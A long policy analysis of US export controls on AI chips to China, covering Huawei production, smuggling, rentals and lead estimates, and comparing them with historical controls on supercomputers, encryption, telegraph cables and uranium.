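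Tencent's statement is more credible than the anonymous accounts, because a listed company has little reason to invent bad news for its shareholders. But American rules are also a convenient excuse for a late model. Tencent said the rule had not yet affected inference or its cloud revenue. Its cloud business grew faster than in the previous quarter, partly because it rented out chips to other companies. The shortage therefore seems worst for the advanced chips that developers want for training.

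One widely reported forecast concerns distillation more than chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible nine-month gap under a headline that also lists export controls as a cause. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers made that estimate in October, before the new rule. They thought the gap could grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely.

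All these forecasts are also recent, and any slowdown that the new rule causes will mostly show up in the models of 2027.

### A large Chinese data center, measured from above

Satellite photographs provide evidence that doesn't depend on company disclosures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, about 286 megawatts' worth, and three of them showed signs of operating, such as moving fans.

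The photographs don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 H100s. The true total could be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as the central estimate and eight times as much as the highest. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

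Horinger is nevertheless big enough to train a good model. If its chips worked as one cluster at 40% of their peak speed, they could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about two days and reach 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. Huawei's chips probably run slower than that, but the calculation helps explain why a country with few chips can still produce strong models. It has enough chips for some large training runs, but runs short when dozens of companies also need them for experiments and to serve hundreds of millions of users.

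China isn't held back by a lack of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has about 43% as much data-center capacity as the United States, but has received only about a seventh as much AI compute. The comparison is rough because the capacity figures include ordinary data centers. Horinger uses a lot of electricity for the computing it does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its current power at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Amazon's 2023 cluster used about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 equivalent.

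### What Huawei can make

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year. The full Epoch AI report behind that summary projects that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the top of the range, Huawei's total computing power would be only 6% of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

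High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main obstacle to making more. Chinese companies bought over 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how little HBM comes from Chinese factories:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
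| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects that without it, Huawei will produce only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than this year, even though Chinese memory makers are expanding fast. Nvidia's output could be close to 100 million by then.

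As Chinese factories make more memory, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's EUV machines. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei plans to compensate by combining more silicon in each chip and linking more chips in each system, but this raises the risk of faults, and Nvidia is doing the same with better silicon. The first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 should arrive in late 2028, four years after the B200. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

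Software adds to the difficulty. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Chinese developers may have made progress since. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. If so, large-scale training on domestic hardware is possible, though the number of parameters doesn't show how good the model is or how much the Chinese chips slowed the work.

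DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would take half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 and add computing power equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger.

Huawei's chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in inference, where memory speed often matters most, than in training. Huawei's 950DT can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, slightly more than Nvidia's H100. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar. This fits Lau's expectation that Chinese suppliers will gradually take on inference. A country that moves its inference to domestic chips can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training.

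### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies have relied on foreign data centers for more computing power than Huawei can supply in a year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the new rule, so it is now probably far too high, but it shows how much growth Chinese developers could lose.

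Renting was getting harder even before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that Nvidia's partners had to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. Racks of B300s were selling on the black market for $2.8 million. After the rule, Tencent gave up some computing contracts it had already paid for. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. Some of that fall may have other causes, but we would expect one if Chinese customers were leaving the market.

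Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It combines two methods. One starts from the nearly 300,000 that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells, which gives 700,000. These results are fairly close, given that each method could be wrong by a factor of about three. On the combined estimate, smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is over half of what Huawei will make in 2026.

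The $3.2 billion discrepancy between Chinese and Malaysian customs records provides a partial check on Epoch AI's total. The servers that China recorded cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which suggests they are AI hardware. At those prices, the discrepancy would amount to about 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Stewart notes that it is consistent with established smuggling cases but doesn't prove that the servers were diverted. Epoch AI's total would already include these servers.

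It's unclear whether smuggling can replace lost rentals. Two alleged cases account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list, so a few successful prosecutions could greatly reduce the supply. But investigators are more likely to notice large operations than small ones. If the detection rate is 10%, the low end of Epoch AI's range, prosecuting the known cases would leave most of the trade in place.

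### Can strict controls secure a lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it blocked smuggling, remote access and distillation, and tightened controls on chip-making tools. The figure is part of a scenario, not a measurement, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back.

The simple formula for the lag supports the lower end of that range better than the upper end. Anthropic cites a study which found that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which the formula translates into a lead of between eight and nine months. If Chinese developers had only new Huawei chips and American developers had only new Nvidia chips, the 25-fold difference would give a lead of about 11 months, and a hundredfold difference in 2028 would give 16. A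 24-month lead would require a 900-fold difference.

Anthropic could fairly reply that the formula leaves out two of the company's main points. One is that Anthropic thinks extra compute also helps a developer discover new methods first, especially once AI does much of the research, whereas the formula assumes that Chinese developers learn those methods immediately. The other is distillation, which shortens the lag today. A lead of about a year therefore looks achievable if the United States closes all these routes together. A two-year lead would probably depend on American AI speeding up research in ways that Chinese companies couldn't copy.

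Selling China more chips would ease the constraint on its developers. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, since three million H200s equal roughly three years of Huawei's output. Huawei also has no spare chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off overseas sales to serve customers at home. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, imported Nvidia chips mostly add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's.

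### Does denial speed up Chinese chip-making?

Nvidia argued in the H20 dispute that a ban strengthens Huawei. This argument suits Nvidia's interests, because the controls cost it sales, but others share at least part of it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts told AFP the restrictions limit access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who also expect a faster shift to domestic chips for inference. One of them admitted that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time", which is notable because the newspaper usually plays down the effect of American controls.

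The argument that chip limits help Huawei is strongest for software. Nvidia improved its own software partly by working with leading AI companies that pushed its chips to their limits. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, because the chip shortage forces them to get more out of Huawei's chips and many are willing to share their methods. Each developer that moves its work to Huawei also makes the move easier for the next. This progress could outlast the controls, since companies that have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to switch back to Nvidia.

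It's much weaker on manufacturing. Chinese chipmakers can use revenue from new customers to pay for factories, but that won't get SMIC an EUV machine or let a memory maker quickly learn to produce HBM. Tao cites SMIC's growth from 1.02 million wafers a month to about 1.12 million a year later. That total is weak evidence about AI chips because it covers every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars and household appliances. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand from companies that can't get Nvidia chips won't raise its output much in the next two years.

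Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Anthropic points out that Made in China 2025 and a large state investment fund for chips both began years earlier. Chinese officials have since discouraged or blocked purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them. In July 2026, according to The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026), Beijing let companies buy H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" but kept its goal of self-sufficiency. China would therefore have pursued its own chips anyway, and the controls have probably changed mainly how urgently it does so. After Beijing's July decision, Nvidia stopped all sales to China.

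Chip limits can both slow Chinese developers and help their domestic suppliers grow, because the two effects operate at different speeds. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau, speaking about Tencent, expects the American embargo to slow AI down and Chinese suppliers to catch up. The evidence on HBM and lithography suggests that catching up will take until at least 2030. Until then, the shortage will probably hurt Chinese developers more than the growth of their domestic suppliers helps them. Whether the limits still favour the United States on balance after that depends on how soon China can mass-produce advanced chip-making tools and memory.

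## Earlier controls on computers and encryption

The United States restricted the sale of computing power long before it restricted AI chips. From 1949 it worked with its allies to keep advanced technology, including computers, from communist countries, and until 2000 it tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. The limits on computer exports probably held back the Soviet Union for decades, but the computing power they allowed then rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years. The encryption controls failed because people could publish what the government wanted to control. AI resembles both cases, because chips have to be made and shipped, as computers do, while a model's weights are a file that can be published, as encryption software was.

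### CoCom and the supercomputer

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept a common list of goods that members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom could stop a member's exports, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed government approval.

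Supercomputers were easy to control because only a few existed and American companies made almost all of them. Each machine cost millions of dollars, needed special power and cooling, and depended on the maker's engineers. After Japanese companies began to compete, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. Buyers in some countries had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or audits of what the computer was doing.

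Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged the Cold War controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study commissioned by the US government. They knew of few cases in which an adversary had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. Soviet computers did lag behind American ones. The Elbrus-2, the most powerful machine the Soviet Union put into series production, came out in the mid-1980s and could perform 94 million operations per second, while the American Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976. But the Soviet chip industry was poor for many reasons, so the controls explain only part of the gap.

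The controls also gave some countries a reason to build their own machines. India's weather bureau got a Cray in 1986, under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by linking processors that anyone could buy. Their Param 8600 of 1992 used 64 of these processors to reach a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second. By 1995, more than 30 Param machines were running in India and abroad.

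### A limit that rose almost a thousandfold

The United States and Japan at first controlled a list of named computers. In 1991 they switched to a numerical limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating of a single processor was:

MTOPS = R × (1/3 + W/96)

R is the number of operations the processor can perform per second, in millions, and W is the bit length of the numbers it works on. A processor that performs 300 million operations per second rates 300 MTOPS on 64-bit numbers and 200 on 32-bit numbers. Today's measure for AI chips, total processing performance, also combines speed with bit length.

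Before 1996 the limit was the general definition of a supercomputer. From 1996 it applied to a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (12,500 for military buyers) |
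| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The licensing threshold rose seven times in eight years. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many of them would therefore have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

### The Goodman test

Goodman and colleagues wanted to set the limit in a way that didn't depend on lobbying. They argued that controls on computers rest on three premises: some important military problems need a lot of computing power, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them controllable.

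Their test of whether controls are viable compares the power of the best computer that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer with the least power that an important military use requires. Controls are viable only while some important uses need more power than that computer has. Better processors raise the power that determined buyers can get, while better algorithms reduce the power that a given use requires. New and more demanding uses can keep the controls worthwhile for longer.

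Whether a computer is controllable depends on its size, age and price, how many units the maker has sold, whether dealers sell it, and how easily the owner can add processors. Manufacturers' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. In 1994, Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the small version of such a machine and add processors to get a computer that would have needed a licence. The team assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after release, when a second-hand market had formed.

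In mid-1995 they put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and over 16,000 by the end of the decade. They found one group of military uses that started at about 7,000, including the development of acoustic sensors, and another at about 10,000, including weather forecasts detailed enough for military operations. The controls could therefore still protect some military uses, but the traditional reasons for them had gone. Anyone could now get enough computing power to design a working nuclear weapon, and basic codebreaking uses had also fallen below the uncontrollable level.

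The figures for military uses came mostly from American users, who had little experience working out the smallest computer they could manage with. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware might find better methods and need less computing power. If so, the controls were weaker than the test suggested.

The government set its 1996 limit for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS, as the study's figures would suggest, but left it there until 1999, although the study had recommended a review every year. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past" in a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They had trouble finding extremely important uses that hostile countries would probably pursue and that would suffer badly without computers that governments could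 still control.

### Clusters of ordinary processors

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together over a network. In the 1990s these computers were widely sold and the software that coordinated them was free online, so governments could not control either.

In 2000, the US export-control limit for computers going to China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The fastest mass-market processor at the time was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty of them would reach 70,000 on paper. GAO concluded that the ability to link computers in this way made the whole control system ineffective.

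GAO also found that MTOPS had become a bad measure of a single computer. The rating depended almost entirely on the processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory and how fast data moved between the parts of the machine. Government and industry experts had found in 1997 that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Two equally useful computers could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit.

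The same weakness makes the 70,000 figure less impressive than it sounds. In 1995 the networks in most clusters were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well when each computer could work independently on its part of a problem, but badly at tasks such as weather prediction, where the computers had to exchange results constantly. Officials at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one.

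Government agencies disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible, but according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. Both had a point, since how well a cluster performs depends on the problem. For work that didn't divide easily, the spread of commercial machines with many processors weakened the controls more than clusters did, which is why Goodman and colleagues had based their uncontrollable level on these machines. By 1995 they were faster than nearly everything that Russia, China and India had built. The controls were failing because American companies sold better ordinary computers each year, not because the target countries had caught up.

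Industry pressure sped up the decline. The increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS followed a letter from a coalition of computer companies. The White House justified the increase by predicting that ten manufacturers would soon sell machines of about that power, but GAO found in May 2002 that only one did. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. In 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's much looser successor, approved a new performance measure, weighted teraflops, which counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more.

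### From supercomputers to AI chips

Judged by the features that Goodman and colleagues used, AI chips look harder to control than the computers of 1995. The chips are small, and Nvidia makes millions of them a year. Server makers and resellers handle many sales, and owners can always add more chips. The team treated half a million dollars as a crucial price because many universities and company departments could afford a computer that cost less. The AI servers that apparently reached China through Malaysia cost far less.

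Officials also used to have a better chance of tracing a diverted computer. When Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers in breach of American rules, the United States found out and spent two years negotiating their removal to a civilian centre. A Sun computer that reached a Chinese military institute in 1997 went back to the United States the same year. By contrast, nobody knows where most of the AI chips smuggled into China are.

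Even so, AI chips are easier to control than supercomputers became in one respect, because ordinary processors can't replace them. In the 1990s, cheap processors made for office workstations became good enough to replace the special ones in supercomputers, but today's ordinary processors are far too slow to train a large model. The nearest mass-market substitute is the gaming chip, and the best gaming chips come from Nvidia too. The 2023 limit on AI chips covered one of them, the RTX 4090, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Controls had also covered ordinary products in the early 1990s, when workstation makers found that the law classed some of their machines as supercomputers.

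Clustering doesn't defeat controls on AI chips in the same way either. A weapons laboratory that needed one powerful machine might have used twenty desktop computers instead. Leading AI developers already build clusters from the best chips they can get, so someone with weaker chips needs an even bigger cluster. Connections between processors were a possible point of control in the 1990s, as they were in the 2022 chip rule. The House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China noted in 1999 that some supercomputers used custom switches that were still subject to export control.

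Applying the Goodman test to AI therefore means asking how many chips a buyer can collect despite the controls, and which important uses need more. Controls meant to slow a rival still pass, because China can't collect enough chips to run agents on the American scale, but controls meant to stop a small group fail, because attacks like those on Firefox need only a server or two. As in 1995, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given use requires.

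The old controls also had better backing from allies than controls on AI chips, which have no body like CoCom. CoCom members could block one another's sales, but McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that under Wassenaar each state decides for itself and can make a sale that another member has refused. The United States raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members' limit was still 28,000.

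### Limits on key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper who tries every key faces:

- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion keys
- 128 bits: 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys

Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. The main purpose was to let the National Security Agency (NSA) keep reading foreign communications. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

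Clusters undermined this limit too. Trying keys suits a cluster because each computer can search its own share without waiting for the others. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, searching for a 128-bit key, the length used in the version sold in the United States, would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years. The export limit had left foreign customers with encryption that criminals could break.

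### PGP, Bernstein and the end of the limits

By then, foreigners could already get strong encryption for free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with long keys. Other people put it online, and copies soon spread abroad. US Customs opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it in 1996 without charges.

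The rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing source code, but that a disk containing that code was a munition. PGP's supporters took advantage of this. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild a newer version legally.

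Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. The State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish a paper about an encryption method he had invented, together with its source code. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. A panel of appeal judges agreed in May 1999 that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did.

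Businesses also wanted the export limits lifted, because online shops and banks needed secure connections and foreign competitors were willing to supply them. A George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States by June 1999. The government relaxed the limits in steps. In 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let anyone post encryption source code online if they told the government where it was.

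The limits did delay strong encryption in ordinary products. PGP was free, but few people used it because it was awkward. Most used whatever encryption came with their browser, which outside North America usually meant 40-bit keys. The controls worked by influencing what large companies chose to offer, and did little to stop people who were determined to hide something. They also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak export encryption that the software still supported.

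### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed to allow strong encryption but keep a copy of every key. The NSA had designed a telephone encryption chip called Clipper, which used 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key built into every chip and would give their halves to investigators who had legal authority to listen in. With each call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the chip's identity and an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation.

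In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. Someone could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would then accept the call, but the block would be useless to investigators.

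Clipper probably failed for reasons other than the flaw. Its use was voluntary, foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose encryption keys the US government held, and people who wanted privacy could use software such as PGP instead. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and the project was defunct by 1996.

### Access through companies, networks and devices

After 2000, governments continued to read messages, but they relied more on the companies that carried or stored them and on breaking into the devices at either end. A 1994 law already required American telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. The law did not require the companies to decrypt messages when only the customer held the key.

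Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was obtaining users' data from companies such as Google and Microsoft, tapping the cables between data centers, and spending about $250 million a year on efforts that included weakening commercial security products. Key length didn't matter in these cases, because the agency collected the information before it was encrypted or after it was decrypted, or relied on a flaw in the product.

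When companies began to design products so that even they could not read customers' data, investigators turned to the devices. In 2016 the FBI got a court order telling Apple to help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI paid an outside company to break in. The FBI later secretly ran Anom, a supplier of encrypted phones for criminals, and read the messages from about 12,000 devices. Operations like these give access to chosen targets at considerable cost for each, whereas weak export encryption had exposed everyone who used it.

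### From published code to published weights

Limits on encryption failed because nobody can recall a published file, and the same is true of open weights. In 2025 the United States exempted weights that were already public from its controls, following the same reasoning it had applied to public source code in 2000.

The law may treat weights differently from code, however. The judges in the Bernstein case based their reasoning on programmers reading source code and using it to exchange ideas, and they said they were not ruling on all software. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way. A developer could still argue that publishing weights is scientific communication. But the case is a weak precedent for either side because the court withdrew its opinion.

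Two practical differences also make AI easier to control than encryption. Any home computer of the 1990s could run PGP, while the best open models need a server with several AI chips. A good encryption method also stays good for decades. The main one in use today dates from 1998, and a government that lost control of it could not regain it. AI models go out of date within about a year, so a state that cannot recall one model may still influence who can build the next.

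Clipper's failure suggests that buyers may avoid AI chips with built-in controls. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, though the company said the chip had no backdoors. Buyers would have a much stronger reason to look elsewhere if an American agency really could switch a chip off. But Clipper's potential customers could get better encryption for free. Buyers of AI chips have no such alternative, so many would probably accept these controls until Huawei or another supplier sells a comparable chip.

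## Earlier control of cables, uranium and rare earths

Buyers of AI chips will accept American conditions only until they can buy elsewhere, and earlier cases suggest roughly how long that takes. Before the First World War, British companies dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain set out to buy up the world's uranium ore. Since 2010, China has twice restricted exports of rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many other products. In all three cases the original control weakened, and the outcome then depended on whether the state could find something else to control.

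### Britain's telegraph cables

By the 1890s a telegram could cross an ocean in minutes. Laying a cable took specialised factories, ships and a lot of capital, and British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's cable length. Tworek (2016), in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network*, cautions that these companies were private and often partly American. But the British government did control the right to bring a cable ashore on its territory. In the late 1890s, after ten years of negotiations, it refused landing rights to a cable between Germany and the United States, so the owners had to go through the Azores.

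According to the historian Paul Kennedy, Britain added cables that touched only British soil for strategy more than for trade. In 1911, officials found that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford. Germany had far fewer. The Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables* says Britain's plan to cut them dates from 1912. On August 5, 1914, the day after Britain entered the war, a British ship lifted five German cables from the seabed near Emden and cut them, according to a US Department of Defense publication. German submarines later cut every cable from Britain except those across the Atlantic, as Tworek reports, but Britain had other routes and a navy to protect repair ships. The Oxford museum concludes that the empire's cable traffic continued almost without interruption.

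The German government had anticipated the danger and had supported the radio company Telefunken since 1903. By 1914 Telefunken had built stations in Germany's African and Pacific colonies and on the American east coast. Britain and its allies captured the colonial stations within months of the war's start, but the main transmitter at Nauen, near Berlin, was out of their reach. In 1914 it was the only European station that could transmit to North America, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. Its range grew from about 6,500 kilometres in early 1915 to nearly 14,500 by that November, although about a tenth of its transmissions to the United States failed to arrive.

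From 1916 German officials planned a worldwide radio network with large stations in neutral countries, where Britain couldn't destroy them. They wanted sites in Mexico, South America, China and the Dutch East Indies. In China they worked through a Danish engineer, Sophus Larsen, and told him to avoid written evidence of who was paying. Chinese officials suspected German backing and asked for proof that he had £500,000 of his own. Larsen couldn't reach his backers safely, so he passed the contract to a Japanese company to keep it from a British one. The station in Java never communicated properly with Nauen during the war, so after more than a decade of work Germany's substitute for cables was still incomplete when it was most needed.

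Germany also sent messages over other countries' lines. Sweden passed on German diplomatic telegrams, but over British-owned cables, according to the CIA's *Under the Wire*. In January 1917 the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in case the United States entered the war. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, traces his coded telegram from Berlin to Copenhagen, through London, and on to Washington and Mexico City. The British navy's codebreakers, known as Room 40, read it. Britain gave the text to the American government, newspapers published it, and President Wilson cited it when he asked Congress in April to declare war.

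The telegram was only one reason America entered the war, since Germany had also resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. Still, reading the message probably helped Britain more than blocking it would have. Interception worked only while Germany didn't notice it, so Britain obtained a second copy in Mexico City to hide that it was reading traffic on an American diplomatic line. *The Invisible Weapon* (Headrick, 2012) describes telecommunications as an instrument of peace that rival states turn into a weapon in wartime.

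After the war, radio gradually ended Britain's power to cut others off. By the 1930s competition from shortwave radio, together with the Depression, had almost bankrupted the cable companies. But anyone with a receiver can pick up a radio signal, and British codebreakers kept reading foreign messages long after the cables had lost their importance.

### Uranium ore and enrichment

In the early 1940s, rich uranium ore seemed to be the scarce input for an atomic bomb. The best came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where some ore was about 65% uranium oxide, compared with usually less than 1% in American ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to secure a supply and keep it from everyone else, above all the Soviet Union.

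The staff of General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, searched tens of thousands of documents for signs of uranium and gathered information on more than fifty countries. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the United States and Britain set up the trust in 1944 to buy mineral rights around the world. The project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. Belgium granted exclusive rights to the Congolese ore, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep theirs from the Soviets. In late 1945 Groves reported that the countries in the arrangement controlled 97% of the world's uranium ore. *Gathering Rare Ores* (Helmreich, 1986) treats the effort as a striking example of dollar diplomacy.

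The figure could cover only known deposits. The Soviet Union sent geologists to search for more, and its first supplies came mainly from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 it had enough ore for enrichment on an industrial scale. Groves wrote that year that it lacked the industry and the scientists to repeat the American project, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States also had plenty of uranium. Once the government offered guaranteed prices, prospectors found so much that the country was the world's largest producer from 1953 to 1980 (DeBoom, 2018).

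A bomb also takes too little ore for anyone to block the supply. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that weapons need, and enrichment raises that share to about 90%. International inspectors assume that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of enriched uranium. If the waste still contains 0.3%:

Natural uranium needed = 28 × (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 6,100 kg

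The world's mines now produce over 50,000 tonnes of uranium a year, so a state needs to divert only about 0.01% of that.

Enriching those six tonnes is much harder. It would take about 5,000 early-model centrifuges a year, and each needs special metals, precise bearings and an unusual power supply. Governments therefore moved their controls from ore to equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency and promises them access to civilian nuclear technology in return. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, seven exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a list of equipment that members would sell only if the buyer accepted inspection. The seven included the Soviet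 Union, which Groves had tried to shut out.

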